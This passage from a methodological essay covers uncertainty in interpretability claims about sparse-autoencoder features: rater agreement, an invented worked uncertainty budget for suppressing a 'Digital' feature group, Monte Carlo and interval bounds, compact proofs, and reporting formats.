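Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were, leaving readers to judge. They deliberately included some features with mixed meanings, such as one in their "Michael Jordan" supernode that was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Including such a feature can be reasonable for one prompt, but another analyst might leave it out.

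For the Dallas prompt, a person put 21 features into five named supernodes, while Birardi and Paulo's rules put 458 features into eight. Birardi and Paulo used each version of the Dallas features to try to redirect questions about the other 49 states to Austin. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human groups, and none with random features. The features for the other states always came from the automatic method, so the result for the human groups also depended on automatically chosen features. Still, very different groupings passed the test about equally well. The test can confirm that a group has the effect its name suggests, but not that it contains the right features.

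Automated methods also depend on the analyst's choices. Birardi and Paulo refined their thresholds on pilot graphs and did not measure how much the groups depend on those thresholds. Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand. They measured group separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when groups overlap. Their preferred method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. Another method reached 0.27 with 64 groups, but its groups were much less equal in size and more often mixed neurons with opposite effects.

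To measure how much a claim depends on who grouped the features, several analysts could group the same graph independently and then each suppress their own "Digital" group. If the "DAG" logit drops by nearly the same amount each time, the claim depends little on the analyst, even if the groups contain different features.

### Agreement between raters

Many papers support their names by showing that raters agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

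$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged interpretations of 40 SAE features. They agreed on 70% of one set of category labels, with a kappa of 0.58, which implies a chance agreement of about 29%. They agreed more closely on how plausible the interpretations were, with a kappa of 0.84, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

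Correcting agreement for chance matters when one answer is much more common. If two raters each call 95% of texts inactive, they will agree on about 90% by chance. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as human annotators in 97.3% of their predictions about 30 features, but the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and human annotators had nearly identical distributions of ratings over 100 features. This is weaker evidence, because two raters could have identical distributions and still disagree about most individual features.

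Raters can agree completely on a wrong name. Anyone who saw only the examples for the addition feature might have called it "sum ends in 5", and ten raters who did so would all be wrong. Adding raters reduces the effect of individual carelessness, but it doesn't correct for misleading examples that all the raters see.

### Estimating how often raters are wrong

The simplest way to estimate how often names are wrong is to have raters name features whose meaning is known. If they name 45 out of 50 correctly, their accuracy is 90%, with a standard uncertainty of about 4 percentage points. Researchers could also mix in names that belong to other features and count how often raters accept them. However, known answers mostly come from easy or artificial cases, and raters may do worse on an abstract feature in the middle of a language model.

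In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, so they knew which concept had changed. Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the known changes less well, whereas the automated scores that Ameisen and colleagues used improved as their dictionaries grew. The models and dictionaries are too different for a direct comparison, but automated scores for language models would also be worth checking against known answers.

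Without known answers, it is still possible to estimate accuracy from the pattern of agreement among at least three raters. Suppose they judge whether names are right or wrong, and rater $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$, whatever the true answer. If their errors are independent, raters $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

$$a_{ij} = p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

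Three raters give three such equations, which we can solve for each accuracy:

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

If the first two raters agree on 82% of names, and each agrees with the third on 74%, then the first two are each 90% accurate and the third is 80% accurate, assuming all three do better than chance. Fuller versions of this method allow different error rates for different answers.

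The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. For example, 20% of features might have misleading examples, with each rater wrong 95% of the time on those features and right 95% of the time on the rest. Any two raters would then agree on 90.5% of features, and the method would estimate their accuracy at 95% when it is actually 77%. Language models with similar training may well share errors like this, so using three of them as raters does not remove the need for known answers.

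### Four names on one path

An explanation usually needs several names to be right at once. Suppose each of the names "Digital", "say D_", "say DA_" and "say DAG" has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

If the errors always occur together, the chance is 0.90. If no two names are ever wrong at the same time, the four 10% risks add up, and it falls to 0.60. In general,

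$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_i(1-p_i)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all right})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

The naming errors are likely to have shared causes, because the same analyst probably named all four features from the same text collection. If there is a 5% chance that something spoils all the names at once, and errors are otherwise independent, the probability that all four names are right is 0.77. Correlated errors widened the uncertainty of the path strength earlier, but here they make it more likely that every name is right. When errors do occur, however, they tend to affect several names together.

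The 90% reliability figure matters at least as much as the correlation between errors. If errors were independent, the chance that all four names are right would be 0.81 with each name 95% reliable, but 0.41 with each 80% reliable.

The error rate also depends on what counts as a correct name. If the "Digital" feature were really for words that start with D, the path to "DAG" would still make sense, but a claim that the model recognises a technology company would not hold. Analysts should therefore decide which differences matter before anyone checks the names.

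## Can these errors be combined into one stated uncertainty?

Researchers can combine the errors that affect a number, such as the drop in a logit, into one uncertainty. They have to keep the chance that a feature has the wrong name separate, because a wrong name changes what the number describes without changing its size. The combined uncertainty can still depend heavily on what researchers assume about the part of the mechanism that the dictionary missed.

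The following budget for a claim about the "Digital" features illustrates both points. All of its numbers are invented.

### A measurement equation for one claim

The measurand is the average fall in the logit of the correct completion when researchers suppress the "Digital" mechanism in the original model. The average is over a stated population of 5,000 prompts, each naming an invented organisation with "Digital" in its name. The researchers test 16 of these prompts, chosen at random. They set every feature in the "Digital" group to zero and let the attention patterns change in response.

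If the logit on prompt $i$ is $z_i$ normally and $z_i'$ after the intervention, the measurement equation is

$$Y = \bar D + \delta_L + \delta_H + \delta_S + \delta_G, \qquad \bar D = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(z_i - z_i')$$

Each $\delta$ is a correction for a possible difference between the measured fall and the fall in the claim:

- $\delta_L$ is the change in the fall if the researchers had averaged over all equally defensible layer ranges instead of using one.
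- $\delta_H$ is the further fall if they had also removed the part of the mechanism hidden in the error nodes.
- $\delta_S$ is the change from using a typical dictionary of the same kind instead of the one they happened to train.
- $\delta_G$ is the change from using a typical analyst's grouping of the features.

A correction belongs in the equation even if its best estimate is zero. JCGM allows an input whose only purpose is to represent incomplete knowledge of an effect. Since the terms are added, every sensitivity coefficient is 1.

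The last three corrections are needed because the claim is about a mechanism in the original model. They would all be zero if the claim covered only the features one analyst picked from one dictionary. That narrower claim would be more certain, but researchers with a different dictionary could not test it.

Before assigning any numbers, the researchers should decide how to treat each source:

| Source | Treatment | Reason |
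|---|---|---|
| Strength of the intervention, attention free or frozen, choice of outcome | Condition | Changing it changes the measurand |
| Sample of prompts | Uncertainty | The claim covers 5,000 prompts, and the researchers tested 16 |
| Layer range | Uncertainty | The claim does not name a range |
| Part hidden in error nodes | Correction with its own uncertainty | Suppressing the features leaves it in place |
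| Dictionary seed | Uncertainty | Another seed gives different features |
| Grouping | Uncertainty | Another analyst might include different features |
| Name of the group | Category | It has no magnitude |

The claim could also specify the layer range as a condition, such as layers 5 to 9, which would remove $\delta_L$ from the equation. Pruning doesn't need its own entry, because it affects the result only through the features that the analyst can see and group.

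### The budget

The average fall on the 16 prompts is 2.0. Choosing another defensible layer range could change this by up to 0.45 in either direction. The researchers judge from the error nodes' edges that the hidden part of the mechanism could add between 0 and 0.9. They take the spread between seeds and between analysts from earlier experiments with similar dictionaries.

| Source | Information | Correction | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
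|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Standard deviation 0.8, $n = 16$ | 0 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Layer range | ±0.45, rectangular | 0 | 0.26 | 21% |
| Hidden part | 0 to 0.9, rectangular | +0.45 | 0.26 | 21% |
| Dictionary seed | Standard deviation 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 19% |
| Grouping | Standard deviation 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 27% |

The limits for the hidden part lie entirely on one side of zero. In such cases, JCGM suggests moving the estimate to the midpoint, hence the correction of +0.45. The result is

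$$y = 2.0 + 0.45 = 2.45$$

$$u_c = \sqrt{0.20^2+0.26^2+0.26^2+0.25^2+0.30^2} \approx 0.57$$

With a coverage factor of $k=2$, the expanded uncertainty is 1.14, so the fall is 2.45 ± 1.14, or between 1.31 and 3.59.

Researchers who considered only the scatter between prompts would report 2.0 ± 0.4. That range does not even include 2.45.

Testing 1,600 prompts instead of 16 would reduce the combined uncertainty only from 0.57 to 0.54. If the seeds and analysts vary independently, averaging the results of four dictionaries and four analysts would reduce it to 0.46, because that halves the two largest terms that averaging can reduce.

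Each entry also depends on assumptions that could be wrong:

- **Prompts.** The 0.20 assumes 16 independent prompts. If they were really four groups of four near-identical names, the standard uncertainty would be closer to $0.8/\sqrt{4} = 0.40$. Even with independent prompts, a standard deviation estimated from 16 of them is itself uncertain by about 18%.
- **Layer range.** The symmetrical limits assume that the researchers picked a range without looking at the results. Ameisen and colleagues usually picked the range with the largest effect. Other ranges could then only lower the fall. With limits of −0.9 and 0, the correction would be −0.45, which would cancel the correction for the hidden part and bring the result back to 2.0.
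- **Seed.** The value comes from similar dictionaries, so it may not apply to this claim. Features for a common word like "Digital" might reappear more reliably than most.
- **Grouping.** If the 0.30 came from only five analysts, it would be uncertain by about 35%. A value of 0.40 would raise the combined uncertainty to 0.63.

None of these changes would affect the result as much as being wrong about the direction in which the hidden part acts.

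### Which direction does the hidden part act in?

The budget assumes that removing the hidden part would lower the logit further, which would be true if the dictionary had captured only part of the mechanism. Suppose the MLPs' use of "Digital" adds 2.0 to the logit, but the dictionary's features reproduce only 1.6 of it. The error nodes then contain the other 0.4. Setting the features to zero removes only 1.6, so the measured fall is 0.4 too small.

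But a dictionary can also overshoot. If its features add 2.4, the error nodes contain −0.4 to cancel the excess. Setting the features to zero removes the 2.4 but leaves the −0.4, so the measured fall is too large and the correction should be negative.

Shrinkage of feature activations only weakly supports a positive correction, because Engels and colleagues found that shrinkage was not the main cause of the predictable error in their SAEs.

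These are the results under four different assumptions:

| Assumption about the hidden part | Estimate | Combined uncertainty | Expanded uncertainty ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0 to 0.9 to the fall | 2.45 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Between −0.9 and +0.9 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Reduces the fall by 0 to 0.9 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Not part of the claim | 2.00 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

The estimates differ by up to 0.9, though the measurements are the same in every row. If the researchers have no evidence about the sign, they should use the second row. A correction of +0.45 requires a reason to expect a positive sign.

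The exact limits matter much less. JCGM considers a rectangular distribution whose limits are uncertain. Even if each limit could be off by 30% of the distribution's half-width, the standard uncertainty would rise by less than 5%. So it is not a serious problem if the researchers do not know whether the upper limit is 0.8 or 1.0.

An experiment could provide evidence about the sign. The researchers could copy each prompt, replace "Digital" in the copy with another word, such as "National", and record the error vectors for both versions. They would then suppress the "Digital" features in the original prompt as before, but also replace its error vectors with those from the copy. If the logit falls further than before, the errors probably contained more of the mechanism. If it falls less, the features were probably overshooting.

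Suppose this adds 0.6 to the fall, with a standard uncertainty of 0.1. The result would be 2.6, with a combined uncertainty of 0.52. This is better evidence about the hidden part than a pair of guessed limits, but it is imperfect because the new error vectors also contain information about "National" and may put the model in an unusual state.

### Errors that are correlated

So far, the budget has treated the five sources as independent, which is doubtful for the hidden part and the grouping. If the model spreads its "Digital" mechanism over many weak features, the dictionary will probably miss more of them and the analyst will probably leave more of them out of the group. Both errors would make the measured fall too small.

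With a correlation of 0.5 between these two terms, the combined variance gains

$$2 \times 0.5 \times 0.26 \times 0.30 \approx 0.078$$

The combined uncertainty rises to 0.64, and the expanded uncertainty rises from 1.14 to 1.27.

The correlation could also be negative, because an analyst who knows that the dictionary is poor might include doubtful features to compensate. At a correlation of −0.5, the expanded uncertainty would decrease to 1.00. If all five errors were fully correlated, it would be 2.54, and the result would no longer exclude a fall of zero.

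The value of 0.5 is a guess, and the researchers should label it as one. JCGM recommends measuring correlations by varying the inputs where possible. Here, several analysts could each group the features of a small and a large dictionary. The two errors are correlated if switching to the larger dictionary increases the fall most for the analysts who leave out the most features. If researchers cannot run this test, they can report the result for a few plausible correlations.

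### Counting the same error more than once

Many measures in interpretability papers describe the same reconstruction error. The FVU measures its average size, an error node's edge measures its direct effect on one target, and the added loss measures its effect on the model's predictions.

The budget already includes the hidden part, so adding terms for FVU and added loss counts the same problem twice. For example, if an analyst adds 0.40 for an FVU of 0.2, treating it as 20% of the fall, and 0.30 for added loss, the combined uncertainty rises from 0.57 to 0.76 and the expanded uncertainty from 1.14 to 1.52. Converting FVU to a percentage of the fall is also invalid.

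These measures still help decide how wide the limits on $\delta_H$ should be. If the FVU is much higher on these prompts than on ordinary text, a limit of 0.9 may be too low. The measures belong in the report as evidence for that limit, but not as separate lines in the budget.

The scatter between prompts can also contain an effect that appears elsewhere in the budget. JCGM allows a separate Type B term only to the extent that the effect has not already contributed to the scatter. For the hidden part, we can write

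$$H_i = \bar H + h_i$$

where $H_i$ is the hidden part on prompt $i$ and $\bar H$ is its average over the population. If the hidden part is large on some prompts and small on others, the measured falls may vary as a result, so the standard deviation of 0.8 may already include some effect of $h_i$. It does not reveal an average $\bar H$ that is missing from every measurement. The limits of 0 and 0.9 should therefore refer to the average, not to single prompts.

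How the researchers designed the experiment matters too:

- If they picked one of the defensible layer ranges at random for each prompt, the 0.8 would already include the effect of the range, and the separate 0.26 should be dropped.
- If the 0.25 for seeds came from dictionaries that different analysts had grouped, it would already include some of the variation in grouping.
- If they predicted the fall from a graph and corrected it by calibration, the scatter of the calibration would include the dictionary's prediction errors. It would not include $\delta_H$, since the predicted and measured effects would both come from suppressing the same named features.

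A second team can check whether the budget is realistic by repeating the study with its own prompts, layer range, dictionary and analyst. For this comparison, JCGM counts only the components that could make the results differ. If the hidden part is much the same for both teams, each team's remaining uncertainty is 0.51. The difference between their measured falls should then have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2} \times 0.51 = 0.72$, so a difference of 1 would be unremarkable, but a difference of 3 would mean that the budget is probably missing something. We would learn little about the hidden part if the teams agreed, because both could have missed it.

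### The chance that the name is right

Suppose tests on features with known meanings suggest an 80% chance that "Digital" is the right name for the group. We want the probability that both the name is right and suppressing the group lowers the logit by at least 1.0.

If the fall is normally distributed around 2.45 with a standard deviation of 0.57, the chance that it is at least 1.0 is 99.4%. If this is independent of whether the name is right, the chance that the whole claim is true is

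$$0.8 \times 0.994 \approx 0.795$$

Measuring the fall perfectly could raise the probability of the whole claim only to 80%. This limit holds even if the two parts aren't independent, because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. The researchers would now gain much more from checking the name. Raising the probability that the name is correct to 95% would raise the probability of the whole claim to about 94%.

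Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, treat categories in a similar way. They are metrologists, mostly at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, and they express the uncertainty of a category as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. They also show how to continue a calculation when a number depends on a category. If category $k$ has the probability $p_k$ and leads to a result with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, then

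$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \sum_k p_k\mu_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[z] = \sum_k p_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k p_k\big(\mu_k-\mathbb{E}[z]\big)^2$$

(This is a rearranged version of their variance formula.)

A feature's name can affect predictions for other prompts. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the features stand only for "Digital" and a 20% chance that they stand for technology words, and someone wants to predict the fall on names that contain "Electronic". If the features stand only for "Digital", they are inactive on these names, and suppressing them has no effect. If they stand for technology words, the fall might again be 2.45 ± 0.57 (one standard uncertainty).

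The formulas give a mean fall of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 1.01. These figures could be useful for predicting the average over many such groups, but they describe this group poorly, because it will show either no fall or a fall that is probably large. It would be clearer to report an 80% chance of no effect and a 20% chance of a fall of 2.45 ± 0.57.

It also helps to report the full list of probabilities instead of a single score. Bilson and colleagues compare seven statistics that each reduce a list to one number between 0 (certain) and 1 (completely uncertain). For probabilities of 75% and 25%, the scores range from 0.33 to 0.81. They recommend using the full list in later calculations, because the probabilities can rarely be recovered from such a score.

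The 80% accuracy may not hold for other texts. Bilson and colleagues trained a classifier to identify land cover in satellite images from 2020. It misclassified 1.2% of the test pixels from that year but 5.7% of those from 2021. Similarly, a naming method that is 80% accurate on arithmetic features could be less accurate on features for company names.

### Monte Carlo and interval bounds

Adding variances, or quadrature, is the simplest way to combine the numerical errors. Two alternatives give these ranges for the same budget:

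| Method | Range for the fall | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrature, $k=2$ | 1.31 to 3.59 | A nearly linear equation |
| Monte Carlo, middle 95% of draws | About 1.33 to 3.57 | A distribution for every input |
| Interval bounds | 0.05 to 4.85 | Limits for every input |

Quadrature and Monte Carlo agree here because the equation is a plain sum and no single rectangular term dominates. They can disagree strongly for other forms of equation. JCGM's guide to measurement models describes the choice of model as a source of uncertainty that researchers need to consider.

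The researchers could, for example, assume that the named features carry a fraction $f$ of the mechanism, and divide the measured fall by it:

$$Y = \bar D / f$$

If $f$ is between 0.69 and 1, this equation gives nearly the same limits for the fall as before, 2.0 to 2.9. The Monte Carlo mean changes from 2.45 to 2.39, so the choice of equation hardly matters.

But suppose the dictionary is poor, and $f$ could be anywhere between 0.2 and 1. For this source alone, the propagation law gives 3.3 with a standard uncertainty of 1.3, while Monte Carlo gives a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. The law does not capture the long tail of large values from dividing by a small fraction. Quadrature fails in such cases and when features switch on or off.

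According to ISO/IEC (2008), the Monte Carlo supplement to the GUM works for any measurement model with a single output and any specified input distributions. A claim about both the logit and an intermediate feature such as "say D_" has two outputs, which are probably correlated. Another JCGM supplement extends the method to any number of outputs.

Monte Carlo still requires someone to choose the distributions and correlations, including the sign of the hidden part.

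Interval bounds avoid assumptions about correlation by adding up the limits of all the errors. The prompt, seed and grouping terms have no fixed limits, so the range in the table uses two standard uncertainties for each:

$$0.40 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 2.40$$

Each of the three approximate limits has about a 5% chance of failing. If the limits for the layer range and the hidden part are certain, the total range contains the actual value with a probability of at least about 85%, however the errors are correlated. This guarantee is useful, but it requires a much wider range than quadrature does. If the hidden part could be anywhere between −0.9 and +0.9, the range becomes −0.85 to 4.85, and the researchers could no longer say whether suppressing "Digital" lowers the logit at all. Quadrature would still give 0.54 to 3.46.

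The difference between adding errors in quadrature and adding them as bounds grows with the number of errors. Ten independent errors of equal size add up to about three times a single error in quadrature, but ten times a single error as bounds. Interval bounds are therefore most useful for budgets with a few poorly understood errors, and become uninformative when there are many small ones.

### Worst-case proofs

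A proof can bound a model's behaviour without assigning probabilities to errors. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLPs. The models attended much more to larger numbers and copied the number they attended to. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

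The simplest proof runs a model on all of the nearly 17 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid checking every input. They assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would reduce accuracy most.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
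| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, but ignore a dependence between terms | 34.9% | 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but shorter proofs can guarantee less of that accuracy. Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees where the explanation matched a model more closely, even for proofs of similar length. They suggest using the tightness of a guarantee to judge an explanation.

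The last two rows show the cost of ignoring a shared input. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$. A quick way to get a lower bound is to minimise the two parts separately:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\big[f(x,y)+g(y,z)\big] \ \ge\ \min_{x,y} f(x,y) + \min_{y,z} g(y,z)$$

But the right-hand side can use different values of $y$ for $f$ and $g$, which is impossible in the actual model. If $g$ depends mostly on $y$, one can move its average over $z$ into the first part and bound only the remainder separately. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%. Knowing how errors are related can therefore help with worst-case bounds as well as standard uncertainties.

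A larger problem is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. The models' attention depends on a product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation of that product has only a small error. When they approximated the matrices individually and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors do not build up in a neural network. If so, a short proof cannot rule out that they do.

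Paths in an attribution graph could have a similar problem. Suppose each edge on a path has a factor of 0.8 with a standard uncertainty of 0.1, and we take 0.6 and 1.0 as its limits. With six edges, the path strength is 0.26 ± 0.16 ($k=2$) if the errors are independent. If all six edges could be at their lower or upper limits together, the path could transmit anywhere from 0.05 of the effect to all of it.

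*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal explanation of a model's mechanism, whatever method produced it. This may be possible in principle, but the models Gross and colleagues studied had no MLPs, and error nodes represent MLP reconstruction errors. A worst-case proof about "Digital" would have to allow for the worst possible contents of every error node. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees for typical cases.

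JCGM also warns against confusing an uncertainty with a safety limit. The range 2.45 ± 1.14 describes an average over a stated population of prompts, but an attacker can choose prompts on which the mechanism behaves differently. A guarantee against an attacker therefore requires a worst-case bound, even if the best one available is too wide to be useful.

### A reporting template

For a claim about an average effect, quadrature is a reasonable default. Researchers should check it with Monte Carlo if the equation is not a simple sum, and add interval bounds if they know little about the correlations. JCGM asks for enough detail for others to update the result when new information becomes available. It also reserves the term "confidence interval" for results based entirely on Type A evaluations. Four of the five components in this budget are Type B, so researchers should not call 2.45 ± 1.14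 a 95% confidence interval.

A report on the invented example could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Average fall in the logit of the correct completion when researchers suppress the "Digital" mechanism in the original model, over 5,000 listed prompts |
| Conditions | Named model and dictionary type; features set to zero; attention free; list of defensible layer ranges |
| Measurement | Average fall of 2.00 on 16 random prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between prompts |
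| Correction | +0.45 for the part hidden in error nodes, assuming that it adds 0 to 0.9 |
| Result | 2.45, combined standard uncertainty 0.57, expanded uncertainty 1.14 ($k=2$) |
| Type A component | Prompts 0.20 |
| Type B components | Layer range 0.26, hidden part 0.26, seed 0.25, grouping 0.30 |
| Correlations | Assumed to be zero; a correlation of 0.5 between hidden part and grouping would raise the expanded uncertainty to 1.27 |
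| Most important assumption | Sign of the hidden part; if it is unknown, the result is 2.00 ± 1.46 |
| Name | 80% "Digital", 20% "technology words", with the test used to estimate these probabilities |
| Supporting measures, not added to the budget | FVU, added loss, completeness and replacement scores on these prompts |
| Not covered | Other kinds of prompts, other models, which path the effect takes |

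## Is one stated uncertainty better than separate scores or a qualitative account?

The reporting template combines five sources of error into one figure, 2.45 ± 1.14. Researchers could instead publish separate scores, or describe what they saw in the features without giving figures. The combined figure is the most useful for decisions, provided that such ranges contain the right answer about as often as they should. In fields that routinely state uncertainties, the ranges often don't meet this condition.

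### Comparing results and making decisions

A stated uncertainty lets people judge whether two results disagree, for example when a second team repeats the "Digital" study. Comparing a completeness score of 0.80 from one paper with a faithfulness score of 0.92 from another doesn't show whether the results disagree. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, add that physicists need uncertainties to judge quantities calculated from measured ones and to check theories against the best measurements.

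The comparison works only if both teams measured the same thing, and they may not have, even if they use the same name for it. *Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) discusses the width of lines on computer chips. A line with sloping sides has different widths at the top and bottom, and different instruments may measure different averages of the two. Two teams that both report "the effect of 'Digital'" could have the same problem if only one of them froze attention.

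Uncertainty also matters when someone has to decide whether an effect is large enough to rely on. In JCGM's guide to conformity assessment, the consumer's risk is the risk of accepting a bad item, and the producer's risk is the risk of rejecting a good one. A guard band is the gap between the requirement and a stricter acceptance limit.

Suppose a claim about "Digital" is useful only if the average fall is at least 1.5. With a standard uncertainty of 0.57, we can be 95% sure of this when the estimate is at least

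$$1.5 + 1.645\times 0.57 \approx 2.44$$

The estimate of 2.45 only just meets the requirement. If the researchers do not know the sign of the hidden part, the result becomes 2.00 with a standard uncertainty of 0.73, and the probability of meeting it drops to 75%.

How sure we need to be depends on the costs. If a wrong acceptance costs $C_A$ and a wrong rejection costs $C_R$, accepting is cheaper on average when the probability $p$ of meeting the requirement satisfies

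$$p > \frac{C_A}{C_A+C_R}$$

A 95% threshold makes sense if a wrong acceptance is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, which an uncertainty calculation can't settle.

Another option is to measure again before deciding. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, show how an understated uncertainty can make this look pointless. In their example, one option pays nothing and the other pays $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $-s$ and $s$. For $s \ge 1$, learning $\theta$ exactly before choosing is worth

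$$\frac{s}{4}+\frac{1}{4s}-\frac12$$

on average. This is 0.125 if $s=2$ but zero if $s=1$, because the second option can then never lose. Someone who believes that $s$ is 1 when it is really 2 will see no reason to collect more data. Overconfidence can also have the opposite effect in other decisions, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter expect it to make information look less valuable in many problems of risk analysis.

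A budget also shows which source of error matters most, which was grouping in the "Digital" example. This information is in the individual lines of the budget, so publishing only 2.45 ± 1.14 leaves it out.

### Keeping the scores apart

Ameisen and colleagues think the quality of an attribution graph is hard to reduce to one number, and they measure interpretability, completeness and mechanistic faithfulness separately. Their results support this choice. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but predicted the sizes of intervention effects worse, and a single score could have hidden that conflict.

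Separate scores can also show what nobody has tested. *Case Study*, part of an online framework for judging the validity of mechanistic claims, assesses SAE features as a class against 27 criteria under five headings, drawing on philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. Its verdict under every heading is "weak", but the individual entries give more detail. They report that amplifying a feature sometimes changes the output as the feature's name implies. Six criteria are marked "not tested", including whether amplifying a "deception" feature changes only deception or also fluency and factual accuracy.

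An uncertainty budget has no natural place for such an entry, so the analyst must either guess a range or leave the effect out.

*Measurement-Theoretic Evidence*, from the same framework, gives another reason not to add everything up. It treats a measurement's reliability as a weight on other evidence, so even a perfectly repeatable score cannot make up for a missing causal experiment. If removing an attention head does seem to damage a behaviour, but the head's importance score varies from 0.3 to 0.9 when researchers resample the data, that finding deserves less trust.

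Anyone who has to act on several scores must still combine them, and will do so in their head if there is no stated rule. *Case Study* itself reaches its overall verdict on SAE features, between "proposed" and "causally suggestive", by judgement rather than calculation. Its verdicts are also coarse. For example, it rates the reliability of SAE features across training runs as weak. That fits the pair of million-feature transcoders that shared only 22,000 features, but it poorly describes the GPT-2 SAEs, whose features reappeared in about 75% of other runs.

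It is possible to keep the number and say how much to trust it. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced a notation for this, NUSAP, in 1990 for science that informs policy. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Researchers have since used it in climate science, hydrology and medical research. For the invented "Digital" result, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
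|---|---|
| Numeral | 2.45 |
| Unit | Logits |
| Spread | ±1.14 ($k=2$) |
| Assessment | Optimistic, because it assumes that the hidden part adds to the fall |
| Pedigree | Prompts: random sample (strong). Seed: borrowed from similar dictionaries (moderate). Hidden part: guessed limits (weak) |

The pedigree shows how strong the evidence for each estimate is, which the combined uncertainty leaves out. The layer range and the hidden part each have a standard uncertainty of 0.26 in the budget, so they count equally in the total. But the researchers could check the first in an afternoon by trying other layers, whereas the second rests on a guess about what the error nodes contain. Pedigree marks are also judgements, and because they only rank the evidence, averaging them into a second number would be a mistake.

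### Looking at features before measuring them

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, March 2024), Olah and Jermyn defend a larger role for qualitative evidence. They argue that interpretability is a young field in which even the idea of a feature is open to dispute, so researchers do not yet know which quantities are worth measuring. A physicist in the 1800s could have carefully compared every available explanation of the Sun's energy and still have missed nuclear physics.

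Olah and Jermyn are particularly critical of papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks some property, and then measure the metric rigorously. The error bars don't show whether the metric tracks the property. They give an example from their own team's work on a penalty for training dictionaries. The summary statistics looked promising, but the researchers later inspected the features and found that the statistics had misled them.

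For good qualitative evidence, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or a product of the instrument. The cells Robert Hooke saw under a microscope were convincing without a significance test, and would have been even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

This argument is strong for discoveries. The misnamed addition feature supports it, because a complete plot of the feature's activity revealed the mistake. In the GUM's terms, looking closely can reveal that the measurand is badly defined or that the measurement model lacks an input.

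But structure can come from the data rather than the model. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that some maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier look highly structured mainly because the original image does. Text is structured too, and in the BERT experiment annotators found patterns for random directions as readily as for neurons. A striking set of examples for a feature is therefore much weaker evidence than Hooke's cells, unless the researcher has shown that random directions do not produce equally striking examples.

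A striking picture also can't show whether suppressing "Digital" lowers the logit by 0.5 or 2.5, and Olah and Jermyn don't claim that it can. They want numbers where numbers are appropriate, and expect good metrics to grow out of qualitative work. Their disagreement with someone who wants an uncertainty budget is about timing. Their caution seems right for naming features and finding mechanisms, but researchers have little reason to wait before quantifying the uncertainty in the effect of an intervention they have already defined.

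### Does a feature have a true value?

A more basic objection is that there may be no single true value to be uncertain about. JCGM's decision procedure requires a quantity defined in enough detail to have "an essentially unique true value". Even perfect reconstruction of the activations does not determine a unique dictionary.

Suppose a dictionary represents a concept with one feature, whose decoder vector is $d$ and whose activation is 2. Another dictionary could have two features with the same vector, each with an activation of 1:

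$$2d = 1d + 1d, \qquad |2| = |1|+|1|$$

The reconstruction and the $L_1$ penalty are identical, so both dictionaries have the same training loss. Counting active features instead would rule out this split, but not every alternative. If two features are always active together, a pair of slightly wider-spaced vectors in the same plane can reconstruct the same activations with the same number of active features.

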